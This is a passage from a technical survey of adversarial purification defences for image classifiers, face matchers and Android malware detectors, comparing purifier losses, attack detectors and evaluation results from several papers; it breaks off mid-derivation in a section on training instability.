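Liao and colleagues kept the U-Net and changed only its training loss. One version used the distance between features at the classifier's last convolutional layer, and another used the distance between the raw scores for the labels. Both losses compare the purified image with the clean one, so neither requires the correct label. For comparison, they trained a purifier on the classification loss, which does require labels. The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 16/255. All the attacks are oblivious, although Liao and colleagues call those on the protected classifier "white-box".

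| Purifier's training loss | Clean images | Attacks on the protected classifier | Attacks on a different classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No purifier | 76.7 | 14.4 | 41.0 |
| Pixel error | 75.3 | 13.8 | 55.7 |
| Last-layer features | 76.1 | 67.4 | 71.8 |
| Raw scores | 76.2 | 69.2 | 72.2 |
| Classification loss | 74.9 | 73.2 | 71.1 |

Moving the loss from pixels to features raised accuracy from 13.8% to 67.4% with the same network and training images, which is strong evidence that the pixel loss was the problem.

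However, the images purified under the raw-score loss contained *more* pixel noise than the attacked images. When Liao and colleagues plotted the perturbation that the purifier subtracted against the one the attacker had added, the points were widely scattered and the fitted line had a slope above 1. The purifier was removing the attack and also adding a pattern that helped the classifier. The loss doesn't penalize this, since two very different images can have nearly the same features.

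Such a pattern might help only the classifier used in training. Liao and colleagues tested this by putting the purifier in front of a ResNet, which has a different design. The ResNet classified 71.7% of attacked images correctly, close to the 72.9% it reached with a purifier trained on it and up from 38.4% with no purifier. They also trained a purifier on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. Accuracy on those classes was 65.7%, compared with 15.3% without a purifier, so the purifier had learned more than how to restore particular kinds of object.

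A version of the system won a 2017 competition run by Google Brain, in which 107 teams submitted defences and the organisers ran every team's attacks against them. But those attackers could not compute gradients through the purifier. Athalye and Carlini (2018) reduced the defended models' accuracy to 0% using existing attack techniques (*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*).

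### The Neural Representation Purifier

The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) combines the perceptual loss with a pixel loss and a detector. In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) designed it to protect classifiers that were not used in its training, as well as systems that locate objects in a picture. They therefore took the features from VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and left the protected system out of training. Earlier research had found that distances between VGG features agree fairly well with people's judgements of how similar two images look.

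The same features produce the training attacks. An ordinary attack raises the loss of one classifier, so its perturbation follows that classifier's gradients and often fails on others. Naseer and colleagues instead look for the permitted perturbation that distorts the VGG features most:

$$\max_{x'} \; \Delta(x, x') = d\big(F(x), F(x')\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

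The distance d can be, for example, the mean absolute difference. The attack works like PGD with the feature distance in place of the classifier's loss:

1. Add random noise to the clean image x to get a starting point x'. (At x itself the distance is zero, its minimum, so there would be no uphill direction to follow.)
2. Run x' through VGG and compute its feature distance from x.
3. Compute the gradient of that distance with respect to the pixels of x', and move every pixel by a fixed step in the direction that increases the distance.
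4. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then return x'.

The attack doesn't use labels or any classifier's decisions, but it still transfers well. Perturbations computed on VGG-16 with a budget of 16/255 cut the accuracy of Inception-ResNet-v2, another ImageNet classifier, from 100% to 14.1%. DIM, an attack designed for transfer, cut it to 21.5% with perturbations also computed on VGG-16. The third layer in VGG's third block gave the most transferable attacks. Naseer and colleagues suggest this is because earlier layers hold only simple patterns, while later ones are too closely tied to the labels VGG learned.

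Training then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images x.
2. Make an attacked version x' of each with the procedure above.
3. Pass x' through the purifier P and compute the three losses given below.
4. Adjust the purifier's weights to lower the weighted sum of the losses.
5. Adjust the detector D to tell the clean images x from the purified images P(x').
6. Repeat until the purifier stops improving.

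Naseer and colleagues' description of this as adversarial training in the input space, with a min-max objective, fits only loosely. The attack in step 2 distorts the features of the *unpurified* image, and VGG never changes, so the attacks do not depend on the purifier's weights or adapt to its weaknesses as it learns. Only the purifier and detector are trained against each other.

The purifier has no skip connection from input to output. Networks that sharpen or deblur photographs usually have one, because most of the input is already correct and the network need only learn the correction. Naseer and colleagues left it out because they reasoned that a direct path could carry the perturbation into the output. They report no results for a version with the connection, so their reasoning is untested, but the results from Liao's pixel-trained purifiers are consistent with it. The U-Net, which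 had such a path, let the attack through, and the autoencoder, which had none, did better under the strongest attack. However, the autoencoder's clean accuracy was only 58.3%, and the two networks differed in other ways too.

Naseer and colleagues trained their network on 128-by-128-pixel crops from 25,000 unlabelled MS-COCO photographs of everyday scenes. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors. They compare this with 52 hours on 128 processors for adversarial training of a large ImageNet classifier. Adversarial training would also have to be repeated for each new classifier.

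### The three losses and their weights

The purifier minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pur}} = 0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} + 0.01\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}} + 1\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{feat}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = -\log \sigma\big(D(P(x')) - D(x)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}} = \lVert P(x') - x \rVert_2$$

Here the perceptual loss is the mean absolute difference between the VGG features of x and P(x'), and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) turns a score into a number between 0 and 1.

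The adversarial loss is "relativistic", meaning that it depends on the difference between the purified image's score and a clean image's score. D now gives a raw score instead of a probability. Suppose it gives a purified image 4 and the clean original 7. The plain loss depends only on the 4. Since σ(4) is 0.98, that loss is only 0.02 and its gradient has almost vanished, although the detector can still tell the images apart. The relativistic loss uses the difference of −3. Since σ(−3) is 0.047, the loss is 3.05, and it changes at a rate of 0.95 per unit of score. The purifier therefore keeps learning until its images score about as high as clean ones, when the loss is about 0.69.

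Some invented values show how the weights affect each loss's contribution to the total. If each of the purified crop's 49,152 colour values is off by four brightness steps, the pixel loss is about 3.5. The detector's scores differ by 3, as above, and the perceptual loss is 0.5.

| Loss | Value | Weight | Contribution | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perceptual | 0.5 | 1 | 0.500 | 91% |
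| Pixel | 3.5 | 0.01 | 0.035 | 6% |
| Adversarial | 3.05 | 0.005 | 0.015 | 3% |

If the purifier fooled the detector completely, the adversarial loss would drop from 3.05 to 0.69, but the total would fall by only 0.012. Lowering the perceptual loss from 0.5 to 0.488 would give the same reduction. A change that makes the image look cleaner to the detector is therefore worthwhile only if it adds less than 0.012 to the perceptual and pixel terms combined. Later in training, the adversarial term makes up a larger share of the total. With a perceptual loss of 0.1, a pixel error of two steps and a score difference of 2, the perceptual term contributes about 78%, the pixel term 14% and the adversarial term 8%.

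With these numbers, the detector can do little more than favor one image over another when VGG's features barely distinguish them, such as when one has a sharp surface and the other a slightly smeared one. This fits its intended role in Naseer and colleagues' method, where it restores fine texture while the other two losses restore content and style. In APE-GAN, by contrast, the weighted adversarial loss was far larger than the weighted pixel loss. As with APE-GAN, the shares are only a rough guide because each term's actual influence depends on its gradients.

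### What happens when a loss is missing

Naseer and colleagues retrained NRP with parts removed or replaced and tested each version against attacks computed on several classifiers together. They show the results as a bar chart without printed values, so only the order and rough size of the differences are clear:

- Without the perceptual loss, training did not reach a meaningful state, and protection was poor.
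- Without the pixel loss, accuracy fell slightly.
- With the plain adversarial loss instead of the relativistic one, the purifier was less robust.
- Training on FGSM images instead of feature attacks gave a weaker purifier, and training on random noise a weaker one still.

The failure without the perceptual loss may overstate how much that loss matters. The run still had a pixel loss and an adversarial loss, and APE-GAN had learned to remove attacks with just those two. The feature attacks may be too hard to learn from without guidance from features, or the weights of 0.01 and 0.005, which suit a total dominated by the perceptual loss, may be wrong for the other two losses alone.

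Naseer and colleagues swapped one adversarial loss for another but did not report a version without a detector, so we can't tell from their experiment how much the detector contributes.

In *Removing Adversarial Noise in Class Activation Feature Space* (2021), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a related purifier with a perceptual loss and a relativistic adversarial loss but no pixel loss. Removing the detector lowered accuracy slightly, which suggests that it is helpful but not essential, while removing the perceptual loss lowered accuracy severely. When they replaced the perceptual loss with a pixel loss, the purifier still learned but protected the classifier less well. This is better evidence for the perceptual loss than a run that failed to train.

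### How well NRP protects unfamiliar classifiers

For their main test, Naseer and colleagues put NRP in front of an adversarially trained version of Inception-ResNet-v2. The attacker never used this classifier and relied on perturbations computed on four others to carry over to it. The strongest attack in the comparison computes its gradients on resized and shifted copies of the image, which makes the perturbation less specific to any one network. The table shows each attack's success rate in percent at a budget of 16/255. MI-FGSM is a repeated form of FGSM that accumulates gradients from step to step, and DIM adds random resizing to it.

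| Purifier | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | DIM with shifted copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JPEG compression | 38.1 | 67.7 | 82.5 | 83.4 |
| Liao and colleagues | 4.9 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 82.6 |
| APE-GAN | 32.0 | 44.6 | 59.6 | 74.5 |
| NRP | 3.7 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 31.9 |

NRP is barely ahead of Liao's purifier against FGSM, but its advantage is much larger against attacks built for transfer between networks. The strongest of these succeeded 31.9% of the time against NRP and 74.5% against APE-GAN, the best of the alternatives. The paper's abstract compares the 31.9% with Liao's 82.6%, which makes the improvement look larger. Much of NRP's advantage may come from its training attacks, which also transfer well, whereas APE-GAN and Liao's purifier were trained on FGSM or its iterative version.

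Accuracy on clean images fell modestly in this test, from 97.8% to 95.6%. The drop was larger on the full ImageNet validation set, where a version of NRP that adds random noise before purifying lowered the clean accuracy of a ResNet-152 from 78.3% to about 73.5%.

Because the purifier is trained without labels, it can also be used for other tasks. Naseer and colleagues placed it, without retraining, in front of Mask R-CNN, a system that finds and outlines objects. An attack had cut Mask R-CNN's detection score from 59.9 to 8.1, and NRP raised it to 50.3. On clean images, NRP lowered the score from 59.9 to 54.4. The attackers in all these tests did not take the purifier into account. Naseer and colleagues separately tested attackers who knew more about the defense.

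### Which features to compare

VGG's third block is only one possible place to measure the distance. Zhou and colleagues used what they call class activation features, which give more weight to the features that support the network's answer. The last convolutional layer of their network has K channels, each a grid of feature values fᵏ. The output layer has a weight wᵏ that states how strongly channel k counts towards the predicted class. Multiplying them gives

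$$\Phi(x) = \big[f^1 w^1,\; f^2 w^2,\; \dots,\; f^K w^K\big]$$

The K grids add up to a map of the image regions that support the predicted class. An attack visibly shifts this map, for instance from the animal to the background. As in NRP, the training attack maximises the distance between the Φ of the clean image and the Φ of the attacked image, and the purifier learns to reduce this distance.

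Zhou and colleagues also tried measuring the distance between features and the distance between weights separately, then adding the two. This worked better than using the products, with an error rate of 12.8% instead of 15.5% on CIFAR-10 under oblivious PGD attacks at 8/255. Going by the formulas, the better version learns from ordinary last-layer features, much like Liao's purifier. The weights probably don't explain the improvement. A small change to the image normally doesn't change the predicted class, so the weights stay the same and the distance between them provides no gradient.

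Liao's purifier had an error rate of 46.9% in the same test. Zhou and colleagues had trained it on images from the Carlini and Wagner attack, which tends to stop once the label has changed, whereas they trained their own purifier on perturbations that distort the features as far as the budget allows. The gap seems to come more from the strength of the training attack than from any special choice of features. Their purifier was less effective with classifiers of other designs, with error rates of 18.9% and 20.2% under PGD. An attacker with access to both purifier and classifier raised the error to 95.2%.

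Liu and colleagues combined a perceptual loss with a pixel loss and used no detector. They wanted the pixel loss because perceptual losses alone can lose fine detail or leave more noise than the attack put in, as Liao's purifier did. Their purifier divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, disturbs the information in some of them with noise, and rebuilds those from the rest, so that less of the perturbation in a patch can survive in its purified version. The loss is

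$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pix}} + 30\,\mathcal{L}_4 + 10\,\mathcal{L}_5 + 5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{score}}$$

where the last three terms are feature distances in VGG-19: in its fourth block, in its fifth block, and in the raw scores. During training, the program computes these distances on a random mixture of the purified and the attacked image. The purifier therefore has to produce patches that keep the features right even when some of the attack remains nearby.

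Liu and colleagues made this selection by starting with the scores and adding one earlier block at a time. More blocks helped on clean images and against weak attacks such as FGSM, presumably because early features describe the detail that a good reconstruction needs. But each added block made the result worse against MI-FGSM and two related attacks built for transfer, so the final selection is a compromise. No single layer is best, and the layer that Naseer and colleagues found most useful for making attacks may not be the best one for training against them.

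Under oblivious attacks at 16/255, this purifier raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from nearly zero to 75.0% for PGD and 64.2% for MI-FGSM, both of which were used in its training. After a shorter training run that left out some attacks, a ResNet's accuracy against one of the omitted attacks was 47.5%, compared with 57.5% after the full run. The test used only images that the classifier had got right, so clean accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 87.3% with the purifier, a much larger drop than NRP's 2.2 points. Disturbing the patches destroys information along with the attack, and no choice of loss can recover all of it.

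### A perceptual loss without pictures

VGG features are of no use when the input is not an image. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *MalPurifier*, faced this problem with Android malware. Their classifier describes each app by 10,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it asks for a certain permission or contains a certain system call. An attacker adds harmless entries, for example a permission the app never uses, until the malware passes as benign. There is no general-purpose network for such lists in the way that VGG serves for photographs, so MalPurifier takes the internal features of the malware classifier itself:

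$$\mathcal{L} = 0.5\,\lVert x - P(x') \rVert^2 + 0.5\,\lVert F(x) - F(P(x')) \rVert^2$$

Each term is a mean squared difference. The left one compares the lists of app features and replaces the pixel loss. The right one compares their representations at a layer of the classifier and serves as the perceptual loss. Like Liao's approach, this uses the protected classifier as the guide, but it adds a reconstruction term to keep the output close to the original. Zhou, Cheng and colleagues did not include a detector because they preferred an autoencoder that they could train without an adversarial game.

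The training attack also resembles NRP's. It starts from a random change to a piece of malware and follows the gradient that increases the distance in F. Its strength starts at zero and grows from batch to batch, so the purifier trains on both mild and severe attacks. Attackers have little reason to disguise benign apps, so the program instead flips each of their features with a probability of 0.001, about ten features per app. The purifier learns to undo these flips, which is meant to keep it from changing a harmless app into something that looks malicious.

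This only partly worked. On Drebin, one of the two app collections tested, the share of benign apps flagged as malware rose from 0.51% to 2.55%. Overall clean accuracy fell from 98.7% to 97.0%. The purifier also improved other types of classifier without retraining, but the smallest gain for each type ranged from 8 to 88 percentage points, so reuse needs testing here too.

*MalPurifier* reports accuracy of at least 90.9% on Drebin even when the attacker knows the purifier and the classifier, but there is reason to doubt this result. In 11 of the 17 tests of this kind, accuracy was exactly 95.08%, the same as for unaltered malware, and in four more it was higher. An attack that computes gradients through the whole system and achieves nothing has probably failed for technical reasons. One possible cause is the purifier's sigmoid units, whose gradients almost vanish when their inputs are large.

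The Mimicry attack does not need such gradients. It alters malware until its features resemble those of real benign apps, and it reduced MalPurifier's accuracy to 60% or less. The purifier tends to move such a sample towards the benign apps it resembles, which makes it look even more benign.

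## Using a working attack detector to guide the purifier

The detectors in APE-GAN and NRP learn to tell purified images from clean ones and are not used after training. A detector can also be used at test time to flag attacked inputs, as in Meng and Chen's system. This is a different task, because the detector has to recognise attacks and may never be given a purified image. Some systems use a single network to flag attacks at test time and, during training, to score how attacked the purifier's output still looks.

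*FaceGuard* (Deb, Liu and Jain, 2020) describes a system of this kind for face matching. A face matcher turns each photograph into a list of features and compares two photographs by the cosine similarity of these lists, which runs from −1 to 1. ArcFace, the matcher used in the tests, counts two photographs as the same person if their similarity is above 0.36, a threshold at which it wrongly accepts 0.1% of pairs that show different people. The attacks alter a photograph so that the matcher no longer recognises the person in it.

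### The losses in FaceGuard

FaceGuard needs no stock of ready-made attacks, because a generator G invents new ones throughout training. It takes a real face x and 128 random numbers z and produces a perturbation, which the program adds to x to get the attacked face x_adv. The generator minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{gen}} = \log\big(1 - Q(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + 10\cos\big(F(x), F(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \max\big(\varepsilon, \lVert G(x,z)\rVert_2\big) - \frac{\lVert G(x,z_1) - G(x,z_2)\rVert_1}{\lVert z_1 - z_2\rVert_1}$$

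F stands for the features of FaceNet, another face matcher, so the cosine term rewards perturbations that make FaceNet lose the person. Q is a discriminator that learns to tell attacked faces from real ones, which keeps the attacked faces realistic. The max term limits the perturbation's length. Any length up to ε = 3 costs the same, and spread evenly over the 76,800 colour values of a face that is a little under three brightness steps each. The limit is soft, since going over it by 1 pays off whenever it lowers the cosine similarity by more than 0.1. The last term rewards the generator for producing different perturbations from different random numbers. (The main formula in the paper has this term with the wrong sign, which would discourage variety, but the step-by-step algorithm has it right.)

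The detector D learns to separate real faces from the generator's attacks. Its score is near 0 for a real face and near 1 for an attacked one, the reverse of the convention in APE-GAN. In the usual form of the cross-entropy loss, it minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{det}} = -\log\big(1 - D(x)\big) - \log D(x_{\text{adv}})$$

The purifier estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, so P(x_adv) = x_adv − M(x_adv), where M is the correction. Its loss is

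$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pur}} = -10\cos\big(F(x), F(P(x_{\text{adv}}))\big) + \lVert P(x_{\text{adv}}) - x\rVert_1 + \lVert M(x_{\text{adv}})\rVert_2 + \log D\big(P(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

The two middle terms are a pixel distance and a penalty on the size of the correction. Deb and colleagues call them a "perceptual loss", although neither compares network features. The cosine term, the feature recovery loss, serves the same purpose as the VGG features in NRP, but uses a network trained on faces. The last term, the bonafide loss, is the adversarial loss, which falls as the detector's score for the purified face approaches 0.

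It is hard to tell from the weights of 10, 1 and 1 which term matters most. The printed formula sums the pixel distance over all the colour values, so an error of one brightness step everywhere would add about 600, while the feature recovery loss can add or subtract at most 10. If the program averages over pixels instead, which seems likely, feature recovery would far outweigh the pixel distance.

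The bonafide loss also has the form that Goodfellow and colleagues advised against for image generators. Its gradient almost vanishes when the detector is confident that the face is an attack, so the detector gives the purifier little guidance until the other loss terms have removed much of the attack. The loss then keeps pushing the purifier strongly towards lower scores long after the detector accepts the face as genuine.

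### Who trains against whom

In FaceGuard, only the generator and the discriminator Q train against each other. The detector learns from the generator's attacks, but the generator is not rewarded for evading the detector. The purifier learns from the detector's scores, but the detector is not trained on purified faces.

| Network | Images in its own loss | Network that learns to defeat it |
| --- | --- | --- |
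| Discriminator Q | real and attacked | generator |
| Generator | attacked | discriminator Q |
| Detector | real and attacked | purifier |
| Purifier | purified | none |

The purifier has no opponent either, because the generator computes its attacks on FaceNet alone.

If the purifier left a faint grid on every face, APE-GAN's next detector update would include those images, labelled as purified. The detector would learn to recognise the grid, and the purifier would have to stop producing it. FaceGuard's detector never trains on the grid, so if the grid doesn't resemble an attack, the detector passes the purified faces and nothing corrects the purifier.

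FaceGuard gives the purifier a steadier target. Its detector still changes as the generator produces new attacks, and the detector's training loss fluctuated from about epoch 8 to epoch 40 before it settled, but the detector does not change in response to the purifier. The two therefore cannot get stuck in a cycle of adapting to each other. The detector also remains usable, because it can still recognise attacks however good the purifier becomes. In APE-GAN, a perfect purifier would leave the detector outputting ½ for every image.

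The drawback is that the purifier can now deceive the detector without matching the distribution of clean images. Take the one-number example again, with clean cats at −1, clean dogs at +1, and attacked ones at −0.7 and +0.7. A detector could separate them with the raw score 10(0.85 − |x|), which is positive for attacked inputs and negative for clean ones. A real cat at −1 then gets D = 0.18, but an output of −1.5, which matches no real cat, gets D = 0.0015. Overshooting from −1 to −1.5 lowers the bonafide loss by 4.8 and adds only 0.5 to the pixel distance and 0.5 to the size of the correction. A detector trained on purified outputs would soon learn that −1.5 is not a real cat. FaceGuard's detector doesn't train on them, so only the other losses can stop the purifier from exploiting this error. Adding purified faces to the detector's loss would correct the error but bring back the two-sided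 game, with its risk of collapse.

### How the detector should learn

Deb and colleagues trained several versions of the detector on CASIA-WebFace, a collection of 494,414 photographs, and tested them on LFW, which contains faces of other people. The table gives their accuracy on equal numbers of real faces and faces attacked with AdvFaces, a network that mainly perturbs the eyes, nose and mouth.

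| How the detector trained | Accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Against a generator that was trying to fool it | 50.00 |
| On attacks from a generator that had finished training | 52.01 |
| On six known attacks, with no generator | 91.72 |
| Alongside the generator, without the reward for variety | 95.42 |
| Alongside the generator, with the reward for variety | 99.84 |

An accuracy of 50% is no better than chance. In that version the detector also replaced the discriminator, so the generator kept making its attacks more like real faces until the detector could no longer tell them apart.

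The 52.01% has another cause. A finished generator varies its attacks only through random numbers, while a generator still in training also changes its methods from one round to the next. Deb and colleagues attribute the improvement to 99.84% to this extra variety. Training on fixed attacks can still work, since the detector trained on six known attacks reached 91.72%, but AdvFaces was one of the six. When they trained a similar detector only on FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, it scored 68.63% on AdvFaces and 50.00% on GFLM, which warps the shape of the face.

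The experiment in the first row concerns the generator, so it does not prove that a detector should avoid adapting to the purifier. The generator must make its faces look real while keeping them harmful, whereas a purifier is supposed to make faces look real. The ablation also never trains the purifier without the bonafide loss, so it does not measure how much the detector helps as a guide. The detector's ability to detect attacks is well supported, at least for attacks not designed to evade it.

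### Face matching under attack

FaceGuard purifies a face only if its detector flags it. The main test used 484,514 pairs of LFW photographs, with both photographs in a pair showing the same person. Deb and colleagues attacked one photograph from each pair in six ways, giving about three million attacked pairs, and counted how many ArcFace still accepted as a match.

| Defence | Accepted, real pairs (%) | Accepted, attacked pairs (%) |
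| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.82 | 34.27 |
| Adversarial training | 96.42 | 11.23 |
| MagNet | 94.47 | 38.32 |
| Defense-GAN | 96.78 | 39.21 |
| NRP | 97.54 | 61.44 |
| FaceGuard | 99.81 | 77.46 |

FaceGuard's near-perfect result on real pairs is due to its detector and is little evidence of how well the purifier works. The detector wrongly flagged only 28 of 9,164 real faces, so almost every real face skipped the purifier, while NRP processed them all. The result on attacked pairs does measure the purifier, because the detector missed only 46 of 54,984 attacked faces. Part of the lead over NRP may come from FaceNet's features, which suit faces better than VGG's. The six attacks also differ greatly in strength, so the average of 77.46% could hide a poor result on the strongest one. Without a defence, ArcFace accepts 0.17% of pairs under AdvFaces but 70.05% under SemanticAdv, which edits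 facial features.

All six test attacks targeted ArcFace without using FaceGuard's detector or purifier, so they were oblivious attacks. The tests do show that a purifier guided by FaceNet can protect a different matcher. But an attacker who knows the design could bypass the purifier with a perturbation that fools both ArcFace and the detector, which has only four convolutional layers, because any face the detector accepts goes straight to the matcher.

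A later result on faces looks better than FaceGuard's but isn't directly comparable, because the test defined success differently. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that a purifier built from a diffusion model raised ArcFace's robust accuracy from 0% to 86.8%. The attacker tried to impersonate a chosen person, and the defence succeeded if the purified face no longer matched that person. A purified face that matched nobody would therefore count as a success in this test but as a failure in FaceGuard's.

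### Freezing the detector first

FaceGuard's detector at least keeps learning while the purifier trains. Zhang, Rubinstein and colleagues (2025), in *DDAD*, finish the detector first, freeze it, and then train a purifier to satisfy it. Their detector judges whole batches of images. It uses a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy, which rests on a measure k of the similarity between two images:

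$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[k(X, X')\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[k(Z, Z')\big] - 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[k(X, Z)\big]$$

X and X′ are clean images, and Z and Z′ come from the batch under examination. The value is positive if images resemble others in their own group more than those in the other group, and zero if both groups follow the same distribution. Training adjusts k to separate clean batches from attacked ones as reliably as possible. The purifier, which has the same U-Net design as Liao's, then learns to minimize the sum of this value for its own outputs and 0.01 times the classification loss under attack.

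Zhang and colleagues justify the approach by bounding a classifier's error on attacked images by its error on clean images plus the distance between the two distributions. An attacker who moves closer to the clean distribution to evade the detector can therefore do less harm. The bound assumes that an image has the same correct label in both distributions. A purifier that swaps cats and dogs breaks this assumption, so the method also needs the classification loss. The bound also uses a stricter distance than the detector measures, so a batch can pass the detector and still be far from the clean distribution by the stricter measure.

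At test time, the system purifies a batch only if the statistic exceeds a threshold. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues report 94.16% accuracy on clean images and 67.53% under an attack on the whole system at 8/255. That attack looks too weak to support the second figure. As printed, it raises the detector's statistic at every step and weights it a hundred times as heavily as the classifier's loss. This makes the batch easier to detect, whereas an attacker trying to avoid the purifier would lower the statistic.

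Judging images in batches is another weakness. The results became stable only with about 100 images per batch, and when few of the images in a batch were attacked, the detector often let the whole batch through without purification. Accuracy on mixed batches fell from over 90% to about 80% as the share of attacked images rose to 30%. If an attacker submitted one image and it was batched with 99 clean ones from other people, it would probably not be purified.

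### Correcting each input with the detector's score

A detector can also clean images without a trained purifier. The program computes how changes to the image affect the detector's score, then adjusts the image until the detector classifies it as clean.

Santhanam and Grnarova (2018), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging an Entire GAN*, took both halves of an ordinary GAN that had never seen an attack. Their system, Cowboy, rests on the observation that the discriminator D, trained to tell real images from generated ones, also gives attacked images lower scores than clean ones. To clean an image x, the program searches for the random numbers z that minimise

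$$\mathcal{L}(z) = \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\,\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 - \log D\big(G(z)\big)$$

and returns the generated image G(z). The squared distance keeps the result close to the input, and the second term favours images that the discriminator takes for real. A larger σ gives the discriminator more influence. Without the discriminator's term, this is essentially Defense-GAN, so a comparison of the two shows what the detector adds.

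It added between 0 and 13 percentage points over 20 combinations of attack and image collection. On CIFAR-10 under PGD, the classifier's accuracy was 6% without a defence, 47% with Defense-GAN and 53% with Cowboy, compared with 78% on clean images. Cowboy was less dependable on other image collections. On the MNIST digits, it restored accuracy to 81% under PGD but only 15% under the basic iterative method, which is nearly the same attack. In one test on pictures of clothing, cleaning lowered accuracy from 50% to 34%. The attacks again targeted only the classifier. Cleaning each image took 5,000 search steps.

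The discriminator may also give high scores to images unlike the real and generated ones it was trained on. Santhanam and Grnarova acknowledge this, and rely on experiments to show that attacked images are seldom that different. To flag attacks, they suggest a threshold equal to the average score of a sample of attacked images. Unless the scores are heavily skewed, roughly half of those images would score above the threshold and pass as clean.

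Hwang, Lee and Rhee (2021), in *AID-Purifier*, used a detector that had trained on attacks. It reads the features at two layers of the protected classifier, whose weights stay fixed, and estimates the probability D that the image is attacked. The program then corrects every input u, clean or attacked, by repeating

$$u \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}\big(u - \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_u D(u))\big)$$

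This method uses PGD to counter the attack, replacing the classifier's loss with the detector's score. On CIFAR-10, it takes ten steps of size 2/255 and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its input value.

Such a detector must give useful directions at every point between a strong attack and a clean image, so Hwang and colleagues trained it on mixtures of the two. For CIFAR-10, they scaled each PGD perturbation by 1.5 and blended the resulting image with the clean one in random proportions. An even blend has three quarters of the original perturbation and is labeled 0.5, halfway between clean and attacked. On SVHN, a house-number dataset, the classifier's robust accuracy was 38.17% alone, 46.02% with a detector trained without mixtures, and 49.85% with one trained on mixtures. Training on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, but correcting each image took 0.59 seconds.

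On its own, the method raised an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's robust accuracy only from 0% to 1.35%, and with an adversarially trained classifier, accuracy rose from 51.64% to 52.65%. Hwang and colleagues also tried an attack that accounted for the detector and found that the correction still helped in every case. But their attack formula weighs the classifier's loss against the detector's loss on the *uncorrected* image and leaves out the ten corrective steps.

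Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked the corrected system directly, using an approximate gradient for the corrective steps. They found that the correction lowered the classifier's robust accuracy from 49.3% to 43.8% on CIFAR-10, and from 23.3% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The correction helped only on SVHN, raising robust accuracy from 10.5% to 29.1%, but the original classifier was unusually weak there. They note that standard adversarial training can reach more than 40% on SVHN.

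So the correction, meant to add protection, made two of the three robust classifiers easier to attack. One possible reason is that it can move each pixel by up to another 8/255, and an attacker who knows which way the detector will push can add that movement to the attack budget. A detector that doesn't adapt has this weakness because the program searches for an image that the detector accepts, and nothing teaches the detector to reject the wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues even count it as a distinctive feature that the corrected image may lie outside the distribution of natural images.

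### Flagging what the purifier cannot repair

A purifier can also serve as a detector. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) flags a voice recording as attacked if purification changes its match score a lot, and this worked well for most of the purifiers tested. *FlowPure* (2025) reports that its purifier detects oblivious PGD attacks on images almost perfectly. However, comparing scores before and after purification can miss attacks that the purifier fails to remove, because the score may barely change.

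Matsumura, Tarutani and Miyaji (2026) of the University of Osaka, in *Adversarial Defense Using Latent Anomaly Detection and Image Purification*, tried to catch those attacks with a separate test. Their autoencoder compresses each CIFAR-10 image into 128 numbers and rebuilds it. Training on clean images pulls each image's numbers towards a fixed centre for its class. The anomaly score is the squared distance to the nearest centre plus 0.1 times the rebuilding error. The system flags an image if it scores higher than 90% of the training images, and the classifier labels the rebuilt image.

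The table shows the better of their two versions, in percent, under PGD at 8/255. A defence succeeds if it flags the attack or gives the right label.

| Input | Right label | Flagged | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 79.47 | 9.19 | – |
| Oblivious attack | 68.26 | 11.08 | 79.34 |
| Full-pipeline attack | 0.18 | 30.10 | 30.28 |
| Full-pipeline attack that also lowers the anomaly score | 38.35 | 16.02 | 54.37 |

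Almost all of the 30.28% success rate comes from detection. Defense-VAE, an earlier autoencoder defence without a detector, scored 0.71%, and the Osaka system's accuracy on labels alone was even lower. The detector contributed little against oblivious attacks, flagging 11.08% of them and 9.19% of clean images. Success under the full-pipeline attack dropped to 20.13% with a stricter threshold that wrongly flagged only 0.97% of clean images.

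The last row is surprising because the attacker who tried to evade the detector did worse. Matsumura and colleagues argue that the two aims conflict because staying near a class centre keeps the anomaly score low but leaves less room to change the label. They may be right, but a poorly balanced attack would give the same result. An attacker can ignore the detector and hold the defence to 30.28%, so the 54.37% is not evidence for the defence. A better attack might first find perturbations that change the label, then look among those for one with a low anomaly score. Even without this improvement, about 70% of the full-pipeline attacks produced a wrong label and no warning.

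## Why training becomes unstable and how to steady it

When a purifier trains against a detector, every update to one network changes the problem facing the other. This can make training unstable even in a game with two numbers and no neural networks.

### Two players and one product

One player controls the number x and tries to lower f(x, y) = xy. The other controls y and tries to raise it. The solution is (0, 0), where neither gains by moving alone. The slope of f is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take a step of size η at the same moment,

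$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t$$

Square both and add them. The terms −2ηxy and +2ηxy cancel, which leaves

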